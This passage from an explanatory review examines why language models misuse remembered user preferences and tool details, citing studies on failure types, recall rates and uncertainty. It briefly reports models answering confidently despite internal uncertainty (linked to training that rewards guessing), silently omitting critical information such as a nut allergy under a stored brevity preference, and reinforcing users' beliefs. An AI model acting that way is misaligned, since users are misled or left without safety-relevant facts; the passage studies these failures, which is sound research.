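The theory also works less well when the information is missing from the conversation itself. *ToolHaystack* (2025) gave models requests that lacked a detail they needed to use a tool. In the easier version, over 75% of the failures by commercial and general-purpose models involved values that appeared nowhere in the context. For models with extra training in tool use, 43% of failures were of that kind, 8% involved a misleading value from elsewhere in the conversation, and 49% involved choosing the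 wrong tool. The same missing information led to different errors depending on how developers had trained the model, so the type of error is only a rough guide to its cause.

### Limits of the inference

A single error can have several causes. A model might include a phrase common in film recommendations because the signal from the user's remark was too weak to prevent it, in which case either a stronger signal or a weaker tendency to use the phrase would have prevented the error. If restating Ana's dislike fixes the reply, that doesn't rule out other causes. *PairPref* lists several possible explanations for why models misapply preferences, and notes that they may operate together and that its experiments didn't measure them.

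Correct replies are just as hard to interpret. If the model had recommended a gentle comedy, it might have used the remark about Ana, or it might recommend gentle comedies to most families. Feng and colleagues report on a system that searches old messages by keyword. When users had only implied their preferences, the system's advice passed for 18.3% of the preferences, but it could recall only 13.7% when asked. The published rates imply that only about 28 of the 183 successful replies concerned a preference the system could also recall.

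In some of the other 155 successes, the search may have happened to find the right message for the request but not for the direct question. Others may have been good guesses. Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini was better at using preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user than ones that went against it. A test of tracking should therefore include preferences that nobody would guess, and check that the advice changes when the preference does.

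*ETAMem* also answered 7.5% of the LoCoMo questions correctly without retrieving the evidence. The share was 28.1% for open-domain questions, where general knowledge can help.

A model can also misstate the context without having lost any information, as in the "You mentioned" case. Testing the model's memory would not have identified the training reward as the cause.

A model can answer even when its internal signals show uncertainty. Hajji and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was more uncertain when a passage lacked the answer than when it contained one. The model still answered, and its average correctness score was 0.27, compared with 0.86 for answerable questions. This fits the argument that training rewards guessing, although the experiment didn't test the cause.

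Omissions can have a similar explanation. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models in 100 scenarios and found that a stored note such as "prefers short, simple answers" made every model leave out critical information more often, usually without telling the user. A model that fails to mention a nut allergy might therefore be following a remembered preference for short answers. *PersistBench* examines the related risk that an assistant correctly remembers a user's belief and reinforces it when a neutral answer would be better.

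To test for causes like these, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change the instructions or the reward, as FIGS did when it ran the same scenarios with different system prompts.
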